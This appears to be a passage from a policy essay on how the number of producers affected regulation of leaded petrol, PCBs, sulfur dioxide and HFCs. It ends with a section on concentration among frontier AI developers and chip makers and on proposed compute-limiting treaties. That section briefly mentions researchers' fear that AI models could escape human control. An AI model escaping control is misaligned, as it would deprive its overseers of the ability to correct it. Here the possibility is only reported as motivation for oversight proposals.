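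Despite the cheating, the limits on refineries kept over half a million tons of lead out of the air between 1979 and 1988. This was about 36 percent of the total fall in lead emissions, and the replacement of old cars accounted for most of the rest. The average American's blood lead level fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990. The EPA had forecast that the 0.1 gram limit would cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and bring benefits of $7.8 billion. Most of those benefits came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, the least certain part of the estimate, but the remaining benefits were still about three times the cost.

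### Exports of lead additive

The makers of lead additives had fewer customers at home each year, and they left the business one by one. PPG stopped production in 1983. Innospec, as the British company Octel was later renamed, records that Octel bought DuPont's petroleum additives business in 1994. That left Octel and Ethyl as the world's two largest producers. The FTC, the American competition regulator, charged that they had arranged for Ethyl to close its plant and buy a limited quantity from Octel, at a price tied to Octel's own retail prices. The companies agreed to change the contract, but Ethyl continued to buy from Octel.

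Octel sold increasingly to poorer countries, where refineries often lacked the equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead. Octel Corp.'s *Annual Report* (2004) shows that the lead additive still accounted for about 58 percent of the company's sales in 2003, even though the volume sold worldwide was falling by 15 to 25 percent a year. At 20 percent a year, the market would halve in about three years. The company planned to "maximize the cash flow through the decline".

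Octel, which renamed itself Innospec in 2006, bribed officials to win some of those contracts. The American financial regulator, the SEC (2010), alleged that between 2000 and 2007 the company paid about $6.3 million to officials in Iraq and Indonesia, and promised $2.9 million more, for contracts worth $177 million. Some of the money went to keep lead sales going in Indonesia while the country was planning to switch to unleaded petrol. In Iraq the company paid to ensure that a rival's fuel additive failed a field test. Innospec settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the allegations, but pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and Britain.

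Countries gave up leaded petrol one at a time. Japan was the first to ban it completely, in 1986, according to Our World in Data. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) counts 117 countries still using it in 2002, when a partnership of governments, companies and campaigners began to help them with testing, publicity and refinery upgrades. Sub-Saharan Africa, where many countries import their petrol, stopped using it in 2006. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021. UNEP says the partnership met resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. Some small propeller aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

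No treaty limited the production or export of the lead additive. Britain banned leaded petrol for general sale from 2000 but let Octel's factory at Ellesmere Port, which could make 30,000 tonnes of the additive a year, keep exporting. Limiting that one plant would probably have sped up the switch to unleaded petrol in many countries. It might also have encouraged smaller producers elsewhere, as limits on CFCs encouraged hidden factories in China.

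### PCBs

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are oily liquids that barely burn and do not conduct electricity. Manufacturers filled transformers and capacitors with them and put them in hydraulic fluid, paint, carbonless copying paper and the sealant around windows. PCBs break down very slowly and build up in animal fat. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies them as a cause of cancer in humans.

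Monsanto was in effect the only American producer of PCBs from 1935. It made about 640,000 tonnes, roughly half of the world total, and about a dozen other producers in Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and China made the rest. In 1966 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen reported finding PCBs in wildlife. Monsanto was at first reluctant to give up the business, and an internal memo of February 1970 included the words "we can't afford to lose one dollar of business". But it soon stopped selling PCBs for uses such as paint and copying paper, from which they escaped easily, and American output fell by more than half between 1970 and 1971. From 1972 it made its remaining customers, mainly electrical manufacturers, agree to cover its legal costs if PCBs did any harm.

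Congress named PCBs in the Toxic Substances Control Act of October 1976 and banned their manufacture from 1979. Monsanto, the only company US inspectors had to watch, stopped making them in 1977. PCBs brought in a very small part of its revenue, and electrical firms could use mineral oil or silicone fluids instead. West Germany's Bayer did not stop until 1983, and Russian factories did not stop until the early 1990s.

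Having one producer also made it easier to sue. An American town with PCBs in its water could be fairly sure who had made them, whereas someone harmed by air pollution usually cannot prove whose chimney it came from. In 2020 Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, agreed to pay about $650 million to settle such claims by local governments. These cases came decades after production ended, so they cannot explain why Monsanto stopped, although its 1972 agreements show that it was already worried about liability.

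The ban did not remove the PCBs that companies had already sold. Like CFC banks, they remain in equipment and buildings with millions of owners. Transformers can run for 40 years or more. Workers also contaminated ordinary mineral oil by using the same pumps and hoses for it as for PCB fluid.

Most of the PCBs are in a minority of the machines. A transformer with 1,000 kilograms of fluid that is 60 percent PCBs contains 600 kilograms of them. One with 1,000 kilograms of mineral oil contaminated at 50 milligrams per kilogram, the usual legal threshold, contains 50 grams. The first holds as much as 12,000 of the second, but an inspector has to sample each transformer to know which kind it is.

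Under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals that took effect in 2004, parties were to stop using PCBs in equipment by 2025, starting with the most concentrated fluids, and should safely dispose of PCB liquids and contaminated equipment by 2028. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported in April 2025 that both goals "seem out of reach", and that UNEP considered only 30 percent of countries to be on track. IPEN (2025), a network of campaign groups, also gave about 30 percent for the 2025 goal. Both figures may come from a 2022 estimate by a research group led by the chemist Lisa Melymuk, which found that at most 30 percent of countries would meet the 2028 goal.

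Melymuk's group estimated that more than 10 million tonnes of material containing PCBs remained, mostly in countries that could not manage it safely. The Czech Republic and the Canadian province of Ontario had cut their stocks of pure PCBs by 99 percent in ten years. The United States, which never joined the treaty, had cut its stock by only about 3 percent since 2006. Czech and Canadian officials had to deal with the same kind of scattered equipment, so deadlines and records probably explain the difference more than the number of owners does.

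Many countries do not know what PCBs they still have. The *Second Effectiveness Evaluation of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* lists limited reporting and the lack of a compliance procedure among the treaty's weaknesses. Parties adopted a compliance procedure only in 2023. On 16 December 2025, two weeks before the first deadline, officials attended a webinar on what their national PCB assessments needed to contain (Green Growth Knowledge Partnership, 2025). The evaluation did find that levels of many of the treaty's chemicals in people and the environment were low or falling. For PCBs, this is largely because production ended, since even careful disposal could not have kept up with a growing stock.

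### Sulfur dioxide

Coal contains from under 1 percent to about 4 percent sulfur, which burns to sulfur dioxide (SO₂). The gas forms fine particles in the air that damage the lungs, and acids that fall in rain and kill fish in lakes. The United States emitted about 23 million US tons (907 kilograms each) in 1990, nearly 16 million of them from power stations.

Regulating coal mines, which numbered over 3,000, would have been a poor way to control SO₂. A power station can remove most of the sulfur from its smoke with a scrubber, which sprays the smoke with a mixture of water and limestone, so the amount of SO₂ released can't be calculated from the sulfur in the coal alone. That amount could be measured at the chimney, where owners could also change it. Carbon trading programmes can count fuel instead because few plants capture their carbon dioxide.

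The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 began with the dirtiest plants. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered 263 generating units at 110 power stations, mostly coal-burning plants in the East and Midwest. These units had released about 8.7 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990, over half of the power industry's total. From 2000 the programme covered nearly all fossil-fuel power stations, more than 2,000 units. Congress set a permanent cap of 8.95 million tons a year, about half of the 1980 level.

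The programme worked in six steps:

1. The EPA gave each unit a number of allowances, each worth one ton of SO₂. In the first phase it multiplied the fuel the unit had burned in an average year from 1985 to 1987 by 2.5 pounds of SO₂ per million British thermal units of heat. A unit that had burned 20 trillion units of heat a year received 25,000 allowances.
2. The owner installed a monitor in the chimney that measured the concentration of SO₂ and the flow of gas. If 500 cubic metres a second leave the chimney with 2 grams of SO₂ in each, the unit is releasing 1 kilogram a second, or 3.6 tonnes an hour.
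3. The owner sent the hourly readings to the EPA every quarter. If a monitor failed, the agency filled the gap with a deliberately high estimate, so owners had a reason to repair it quickly.
4. The owner chose how to comply. It could burn low-sulfur coal, build a scrubber, run the unit less, buy allowances from someone else or use ones it had saved.
5. After the end of the year, the EPA deducted one allowance from the unit's account for each ton it had released.
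6. A unit without enough allowances paid a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton, which rose with inflation, and lost the same number of allowances from the next year.

The EPA did not have to prove harm or negotiate the fine. An allowance cost about $130 in 1995, so cheating was about 15 times as expensive as complying. Nearly every unit held enough allowances each year. The programme also avoided the trouble with alcohol blenders. Newell and Rogers point out that lead credits depended on output, while the SO₂ programme issued a fixed number of allowances and limited who took part.

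| Year | SO₂ from power stations (million tons) | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 17.3 | Baseline for the programme |
| 1990 | 15.7 | Congress passed the law |
| 1995 | 11.8 | First phase began |
| 2000 | 11.2 | Second phase began |
| 2007 | 8.9 | Emissions fell below the permanent cap, three years early |
| 2010 | 5.1 | Owners had added scrubbers for stricter rules |
| 2020 | 0.8 | Gas and renewables had replaced much of the coal |

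In 1995, 182 more units joined the first phase early. The 445 units released a total of 5.3 million tons of sulfur dioxide that year, although they had allowances for 8.7 million. Owners saved the unused allowances and used them up after 2000, so total emissions fell only slowly in those years. Emissions fell after 2007 more because of other regulations and cheap natural gas than because of the 1990 cap, and by 2012 allowances were almost worthless.

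Around 1990, government and industry forecasts of the full programme's cost ranged from about $3 billion to more than $7 billion a year. Later studies put it at $1 billion to $2 billion. Congress had let owners trade and choose how to cut emissions, which lowered the cost, but cheaper rail freight also helped. After Congress deregulated the railways in 1980, freight prices fell and Midwestern power stations could buy low-sulfur coal from Wyoming, which some would have done without the programme. Economists led by H. Ron Chan later estimated that trading saved about $200 million in 2002 compared with a uniform standard for every plant.

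### The regional politics of coal

The fight over SO₂ was mainly between coal regions. Mines in Illinois, Ohio, Indiana and northern West Virginia produced high-sulfur coal and stood to lose customers to cleaner coal from Wyoming. In 1977 Congress had protected them by requiring new power stations to remove a percentage of the sulfur from whatever coal they burned. Even a plant burning clean Western coal then needed a scrubber, so it gained little by switching. Oates and Portney (2001), in *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy*, cite Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's history of this episode to show the crucial role of coal interests. Oates and Portney do not think polluting industries generally start environmental laws, but they accept that some industries shape these laws to their own benefit.

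During the 1980s two powerful Democrats held up acid rain bills in Congress: Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the party's Senate leader, and John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the House committee responsible for the bills. A law became possible in 1989, when George Mitchell of Maine, a state that suffered from acid rain, replaced Byrd as leader. Byrd then proposed paying miners who lost their jobs, but the Senate rejected his amendment by one vote. The final law gave power stations in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio 200,000 extra allowances a year during the first phase. It also set aside 3.5 million allowances for plants that built scrubbers, which let them keep burning local coal.

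These concessions helped owners of power stations more than miners. Illinois's coal output fell from about 60 million tons in 1990 to 33 million in 2000, while Wyoming's rose from 184 million to 339 million. Illinois passed a law in 1991 to push its power companies to use local coal, but a federal court struck it down for discriminating against other states.

### Where the sources were few and where governments acted

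| Pollutant | Stage with the fewest sources | Stage that governments regulated |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Additive makers: 4 in the United States in 1974, and Octel by far the most important exporter by 2003 | Cars, petrol stations and refineries, one country at a time |
| PCBs | Producers: 1 in the United States, about a dozen worldwide | Producers first, then each piece of old equipment |
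| SO₂ | Power stations: 110 with over half of the industry's emissions | The same power stations |

Lead was the only case in which regulators left the most concentrated stage alone. The Clean Air Act gave the EPA power over fuel additives as well as fuel, so it could have capped the output of the few American additive makers and let the price ration the lead. It would then not have had to deal with the 600 blenders or the falsely reported gallons. But a cap would also have raised the makers' profits, as the first CFC allowances did, and left small refiners paying more, with no credits to sell or exemptions to rely on. The EPA's choice made more work for the agency but divided the additive makers from their largest customers. In Oye and Maxwell's terms, the limits were Stiglerian for large refiners, who gained an advantage over their rivals, and Olsonian for the additive makers, who only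 lost.

There were about as few lead makers as CFC makers, but the lead makers fought regulation much longer. Octel depended on a product that had no future, while DuPont and Monsanto could easily do without CFCs and PCBs. The small number of sources made it easy to find out how much lead, PCB or SO₂ there was, but how hard the owners resisted depended on whether they had something else to sell. Power companies could keep selling electricity whichever coal they burned, so the heaviest loss from the SO₂ programme fell on the miners of Illinois and neighbouring states, who had no emission allowances.

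## The phase-down of HFCs under the Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the ozone-safe gases that chemical companies sold in place of CFCs, warm the climate as carbon dioxide does, but a small number of chemical plants make them. If having few producers makes a pollutant easier to regulate, governments should have found HFCs easier to limit than CO2. They agreed to binding limits on HFCs in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, ten months after adopting the Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own climate target. HFC emissions reached the equivalent of 1.22 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2020, according to *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024), or roughly 2 percent of all greenhouse gas emissions.

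### Who makes HFCs

China makes about 70 percent of the world's HFCs, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's page *Latest policy measures to tackle end-of-life recycling and disposal of cooling equipment*. A commercial market study, DIResearch's *Global HFC Refrigerant Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025), lists only eleven main manufacturers. Five are Chinese (Juhua, Sanmei, Dongyue, Sinochem and Meilan). The others are Chemours, Honeywell, Arkema, Daikin, Orbia and Linde, although Linde mainly distributes gases.

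Several of the Western companies are the old CFC makers under new names. DuPont spun off its refrigerant business as Chemours in 2015, and Arkema is the successor to Atochem. Orbia, a Mexican group, owns ICI's former fluorochemical business. Honeywell merged with Allied-Signal in 1999 and spun off its refrigerant business as Solstice Advanced Materials in 2025.

| | CFCs in the 1980s | HFCs in the 2020s |
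|---|---|---|
| Main producing companies | 18, with 84% of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1981 | About a dozen |
| Producers in the United States | 5 in 1986 | 5 with production allowances in 2022 |
| Parties making about 70% of the world total | 2 (the EEC and the United States) | 1 (China) |

HFC production is therefore about as concentrated by company as CFC production was, and more concentrated by country. China's share of emissions is much smaller than its share of production. EIA, the campaign group that exposed illegal CFC-11 use in China, reports that the country accounts for just over 20 percent of world emissions of the main HFCs. Much of the gas leaves China in cylinders or inside air conditioners, and some of the rest has yet to leak.

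### How governments reached the agreement

The Natural Resources Defense Council was among the first to propose adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, in 2008, its staff recall in *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026). Micronesia and Mauritius made a formal proposal in 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico submitted a joint draft that year and kept presenting revised versions. Their draft limited HFC production and consumption, gave developing countries later deadlines and required factories to destroy HFC-23, a by-product gas. The Kigali Amendment, agreed in 2016, included all three measures.

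India, China and Brazil at first refused to negotiate on these drafts. They argued that HFCs do not damage ozone and so belonged under the climate treaties, which set no binding targets for developing countries. China softened its position after the 2013 understanding between Presidents Obama and Xi. India followed in 2015 with its own proposal, which would have let developing countries' HFC use grow until about 2030.

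American producers wanted limits on HFCs for much the same reason DuPont had come to accept limits on CFCs. By the 2010s, most patents on the common HFCs had expired and Chinese factories sold the gases cheaply. Honeywell and DuPont held patents on hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down in the atmosphere within days or weeks and sell for many times the price of HFCs. A worldwide limit on HFCs would create a market for HFOs and apply to Chinese competitors too. DuPont had helped found the companies' trade body, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, in 1980 to oppose CFC controls.

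Indian chemical companies had the opposite interest, because they had recently built HFC plants and feared having to buy HFO technology from the companies that had refused them HFC-134a on acceptable terms in the 1990s. India obtained a freeze in 2028, four years after China's. It also obtained a review that could delay the freeze by two more years if demand grows quickly enough, according to *Kigali Amendment*, a page from the European producers' association.

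The Gulf states argued that air conditioners using alternatives to HFCs worked less well in extreme heat. They joined India in the later group and obtained an exemption for certain air conditioners in countries where average temperatures in the hottest months exceed 35°C. Some governments and private foundations offered $80 million to help developing countries that accepted an earlier start.

The delegates finished negotiating the Kigali Amendment at 7.45 in the morning, after working all night. Twenty-four days later, Americans elected Donald Trump, who had promised to leave the Paris Agreement. The negotiators could hardly have designed a treaty from scratch in so little time, and they benefited from seven years of work on the draft. Agreement took that long despite the small number of producers because the governments that had to consent still disagreed.

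### Four schedules

The amendment measures HFCs in CO2-equivalent, so a country can meet its limit by using less gas or by switching to gases that cause less warming. Each group of countries makes its cuts from a different baseline.

| Group | First limit | Later cuts from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Most industrial countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
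| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | 5% cut in 2020 | 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040, 80% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042, 85% in 2047 |

HFC use can still grow under a freeze. For most developing countries, the baseline is their average HFC use in 2020–2022 plus 65 percent of an earlier allowance for HCFCs, the gases that HFCs were still replacing. A country that used HFCs equivalent to 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year in that period and had an HCFC allowance equivalent to 50 million would have a limit of 100 + 0.65 × 50 = 132.5 million tonnes a year. Even after the 10 percent cut in 2029, it could use 119 million tonnes, 19 percent more than it did in 2020–2022.

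*More to offer from the Montreal protocol* cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 5.6 to 8.7 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year by 2100 and reduce warming by up to 0.4°C. The avoided emissions equal roughly 10 to 15 percent of today's greenhouse gas emissions, but most of them come from preventing future growth. The estimate depends on how many air conditioners people would have bought without the amendment and which gases those would have contained.

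The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) says the schedule will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050. The secretariat administers the treaty, but its figure looks high, because the 2024 paper expects the schedule to avoid 3.1 to 4.3 billion tonnes in 2050. If the yearly saving rose steadily from zero in 2020 to that amount, the total would be only 47 to 65 billion tonnes. The secretariat's figure is probably based on older projections of faster growth.

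*More to offer from the Montreal protocol* reports that even full compliance would leave HFC emissions in 2050 only 56 percent below their 2010 level, while pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C need cuts of 75 to 80 percent.

### China's quotas and the 2024 freeze

China gives each producer a yearly quota for each gas. According to CHEAA, the Chinese appliance makers' association, the quotas for 2026 total 797,845 tonnes, 5,963 more than in 2025. The table converts the changes it lists to CO2-equivalent using the treaty's values.

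| Gas | Change in quota (tonnes) | Warming per tonne relative to CO2 | Change (million tonnes of CO2-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-134a | +3,242 | 1,430 | +4.6 |
| HFC-245fa | +2,918 | 1,030 | +3.0 |
| HFC-32 | +1,171 | 675 | +0.8 |
| HFC-143a | −1,255 | 4,470 | −5.6 |
| HFC-227ea | −517 | 3,220 | −1.7 |
| HFC-152a | −63 | 124 | −0.01 |

The changes add about 1 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, less than 0.1 percent of China's production limit of about 1.85 billion tonnes. China could raise its tonnage and still comply with the freeze because it cut the gases that cause the most warming.

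China's consumption limit is loose. Its HFC consumption in 2023 was 769.4 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, 85 percent of its limit, according to EIA figures reported by Cooling Post. Even after the first cut in 2029, consumption could still be 45 million tonnes higher than in 2023. Other developing countries have similar room. EIA found that 82 percent of the national plans approved so far let HFC use grow until at least 2029.

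Chinese producers benefited from the quotas. During 2020–2022 they had expanded output and sold HFCs at a loss to win larger shares of the future quota. Once the limits took effect, newcomers needed a quota to enter, and prices rose. Juhua's profits roughly doubled in 2024. Stigler's theory predicts that an industry will welcome such limits. CHEAA says that the government raised the 2026 quota for HFC-32, which almost all new Chinese home air conditioners use, partly to relieve appliance manufacturers of the higher prices.

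World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat. All but one industrial country met their first targets, and nearly all the developing countries due to freeze in 2024 did so. In developing countries, production and consumption began to fall in 2023, a year before the freeze. Some decline was likely after the baseline years of 2020–2022, when the race for quotas had inflated production, though the secretariat described the decline as "a significant achievement" in an earlier draft. EIA counted 14 of 122 countries with consumption above their baseline, although some countries had miscalculated those baselines.

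According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by mid-November 2026. China, India and the United States have all ratified it.

### American law and the dispute over supermarkets

Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020, and President Trump signed it. Its main Senate sponsors were a Republican from Louisiana, where Honeywell makes refrigerants, and a Democrat from Delaware, where Chemours has its headquarters. Makers of alternatives to HFCs had factories in many states, which helped the bill win support from both parties, according to *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026).

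In September 2022, the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27. Twenty-five years earlier, it had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. Kigali gave those countries later deadlines but did not exempt them, so one of the objections to the Kyoto Protocol did not apply.

The AIM Act requires an 85 percent cut in HFCs by 2036, the same as the treaty (EPA, *HFC Data Hub*). The EPA uses production and consumption allowances like those it used for CFCs. It cut them by 10 percent in 2022 and to 60 percent of the baseline in 2024 (EPA 2026), and will halve them to 30 percent in 2029. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case that sought to curb the agency's powers under the act (Kurt 2026).

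The Biden administration had also set dates after which companies could not buy new equipment that used the most damaging HFCs. In May 2026 the EPA postponed these dates by five or six years for supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. It estimated the savings at $976 million by 2050, but the only effect it fully counted was the lower purchase price of HFC equipment. The rule left the limits on HFC supply unchanged. If supermarkets keep installing HFC systems while supply shrinks, the gas will cost more for everyone who needs it for repairs.

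Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket refrigerators that use carbon dioxide, raised this objection before the EPA made its decision. The company had tripled the workforce at a factory in Georgia to meet the original deadline. John Hurst, who runs the Alliance, told Chemnick that the delay rewarded foreign companies that had not invested in new equipment and punished American ones that had.

Trade associations of equipment distributors and contractors sued to restore the original dates (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). Environmental groups also sued, and *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule* (Chemnick, 2026) reported in July that California had too. Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, sued because it thought the EPA had not loosened the rules enough (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia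 Manufacturer*).

The dispute shows how investment in substitutes can create a lobby that defends a climate rule against the government that enforces it. The lobby did not stop the delay, but the statutory limits on production and imports were still in force in late 2026, even though the United States had by then left the Paris Agreement twice.

### Illegal trade in Europe

The European Union began cutting its HFC supply in 2015, before the Kigali Amendment. By 2024 its consumption was 72 percent below the baseline, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Each company that sells HFCs needs a quota, also counted in CO2-equivalent. A steep cut in 2018 raised the price of some gases about tenfold and made smuggling profitable.

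If a quota costs €20 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, a legal importer pays €28.60 for the right to sell a kilogram of HFC-134a, which counts as 1.43 tonnes. That is several times what the gas itself cost in China or Turkey. At that quota price, a smuggler saves about €340 on a 12-kilogram cylinder.

Smugglers drove cylinders of HFCs over the EU's eastern borders or, like the CFC smugglers in Miami, declared that a cargo was only passing through. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimated in 2019 that illegal imports in 2018 amounted to about 16 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, equal to 16 percent of the legal quota. It derived the figure from differences between customs records and company reports, so some of it may reflect poor record-keeping.

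The quota rules also increased the number of companies officials had to monitor. The EU reserved part of the quota for new importers, and the number of holders rose from a few hundred to well over a thousand within about five years. Some were shell companies set up to obtain a larger share. The EU responded with a 2024 law that required trading experience and charged €3 per tonne of CO2-equivalent for quota. HFC production was as concentrated as ever, but most of it was outside the EU, so the EU had to control HFCs at the border, where its own rules had increased the number of importers.

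Legal HFC sales in the EU in 2025 were 2 percent below the limit, according to *European HFC phase-out remains on track* (Everitt, 2026). This figure does not include gas sold by smugglers.

China has found illegal producers too. VASA, an Australasian trade association for vehicle air conditioning, reports that officials closed plants, fined their owners and seized HFCs after industry whistleblowers came forward. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties to the Montreal Protocol failed to agree on stronger measures against illegal trade and postponed the question to 2027.

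### HFC-23 from a few dozen factories

HFC-23 is the most potent of the common HFCs. A tonne warms the climate about as much as 14,700 tonnes of CO2, according to *More to offer from the Montreal protocol*. The gas survives in the air for an average of 228 years, as du Toit (2024), in *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*, notes. Few customers want it. It forms when factories make HCFC-22 from chloroform and some of the product reacts once more:

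- CHCl₃ + 2HF → CHClF₂ (HCFC-22) + 2HCl
- CHClF₂ + HF → CHF₃ (HFC-23) + HCl

Typically 2 to 3 percent of an HCFC-22 plant's output is HFC-23. A factory that makes 20,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year might therefore produce 500 tonnes of HFC-23. Venting all of it would cause as much warming as 7.4 million tonnes of CO2, nearly as much as two average coal-fired power stations emit in a year. The factory can burn the gas at high temperature for a small fraction of a dollar per tonne of CO2-equivalent.

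From 2006 the UN's carbon market paid factories in China, India and elsewhere to burn HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. The credits were worth so much more than the incinerators cost that owners had a reason to make extra HCFC-22, and the EU stopped accepting the credits in 2013. The Kigali Amendment instead requires countries to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" from 2020.

Countries reported large reductions in HFC-23 emissions, but air measurements did not confirm them. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) found that world emissions fell from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 tonnes in 2023, still five times what countries had reported for 2021. The 2023 emissions were equivalent to about 206 million tonnes of CO2, roughly what 50 average coal-fired power stations emit in a year.

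Emissions from eastern China were also well above the reported level. In the latest year listed in the Ozone Secretariat's *HFC-23 emissions* (2025), China reported 938 tonnes from 23 plants. Sources other than HCFC-22 production could explain only a small part of the gap, though the 2024 study describes its estimate of those sources as uncertain. The most likely explanation is that some plants vent gas that they record as destroyed or never record at all.

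China has already listed these plants, so inspectors need not search for them as they did for the illegal CFC-11 producers. Meters on 23 incinerators and vents would cost little. In February 2026 China issued a circular that tightened the management of HFCs, including by-products, according to IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs* (2026). The parties to the protocol did less in November 2026, when they encouraged countries to share their air measurements voluntarily and asked scientists for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

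### How much the number of producers explains

Having few producers was only one reason HFCs were easier to regulate than CO2. Governments already had a treaty that every country had joined, with definitions of production and consumption, yearly reporting and expert panels. Nearly every developing country had officials who licensed imports of ozone-depleting gases and could add HFCs to the list. The Vienna Convention, the ozone treaty's parent agreement, covered harmful changes in climate, which gave the parties a legal basis for regulating a gas that does not damage ozone. The amendment also extends the treaty's ban on trade with non-parties to HFCs from 2033.

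The Multilateral Fund, which had paid Chinese and Indian companies to close CFC plants, was also in place. By October 2026 it had approved HFC plans worth $174.5 million for 91 countries. Its advisers at TEAP estimated that it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica. The parties agreed on $695 million, or 41 to 57 percent of the estimate, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

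By 2016, HFC users had alternatives for many purposes. Hydrocarbons worked in household refrigerators and ammonia in large cold stores, and European supermarkets were installing systems that ran on carbon dioxide. In 1987, by contrast, most replacements for CFCs had not reached the market. The companies that made HFCs also sold some of the gases replacing them, whereas few coal or oil producers had comparable substitutes to sell.

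Nitrous oxide is a rough comparison for HFCs, because the Montreal Protocol's institutions could also have been used to regulate it. It is now the most important ozone-depleting emission and the third most important greenhouse gas. Most of it comes from farmland, and the parties to the protocol have never limited it. This suggests that the institutions were not enough to limit a gas with many sources, although farmers also lack a substitute for nitrogen.

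Some nitrous oxide does come from a small number of sources. Factories that make nitric acid, for fertiliser, and adipic acid, for nylon, released the equivalent of 47.4 million tonnes of CO2 in industrial countries in 2020, and existing equipment can remove more than 80 percent of such emissions. The treaty does not limit these emissions either. The factories would be easy to find and cheap to clean up, but cleaning them up would not give their owners a more expensive product to sell.

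## Frontier AI developers and their chip suppliers

About a dozen companies make most of the world's HFCs, and about as many build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company first trains a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips to set its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The company then runs the trained model to answer users' requests, a step called inference. Both steps need compute, the computing power that the chips supply.

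Some researchers fear that future models could help people make biological weapons or could escape human control. Several of them want governments to limit frontier AI by controlling chips, much as the Montreal Protocol limited CFC production.

### How many companies there are at each stage

Usually one company designs an AI chip and another manufactures it, using machines that print the circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres, and AI developers own or rent them.

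| Stage | Companies or people |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | 1 (ASML of the Netherlands) |
| Manufacture of advanced AI chips | A small number of plants, mostly run by TSMC of Taiwan |
| Chip design | 5 with the vast majority of AI compute (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei) |
| Ownership of the chips | 5 with 71% of AI compute (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) |
| Development of frontier models | 5 with the most resources, or about 11 with China's leading AI firms |
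| Use | More than a billion people |

The figures for chip design and ownership come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. The five large owners increased their share from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to roughly 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. It would therefore take three or four companies to reach half.

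Fewer companies make AI chips than made CFCs, but Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier models. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, less than a tenth of the world total. A regulator who inspected only the frontier developers would probably miss most of the chips. The large cloud companies that own chips know more about them, because OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these companies for compute, according to Epoch AI.

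*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's share. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated, so an index of 0.25 corresponds to four companies. The 740 companies found dealing in AI hardware and compute were as concentrated as about 18 equal companies, and the 1,204 dealing in models were as concentrated as about 28. Concentration had risen over time, even though more companies had entered.

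These are shares of publicly reported business relationships, such as supply deals and partnerships. Cen and colleagues think shares of revenue would probably show higher concentration. They began their search with 36 model providers, many of them far from the frontier, so their data are most complete for companies close to those providers.

AI has far more users than developers or chip suppliers. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*). The company can see what people ask its models, but nobody can see how people use a model they have downloaded to their own computers.

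### Chip tracking and data-centre monitoring

The most detailed proposal for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

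The 10²⁴ limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and many recent models took far more.

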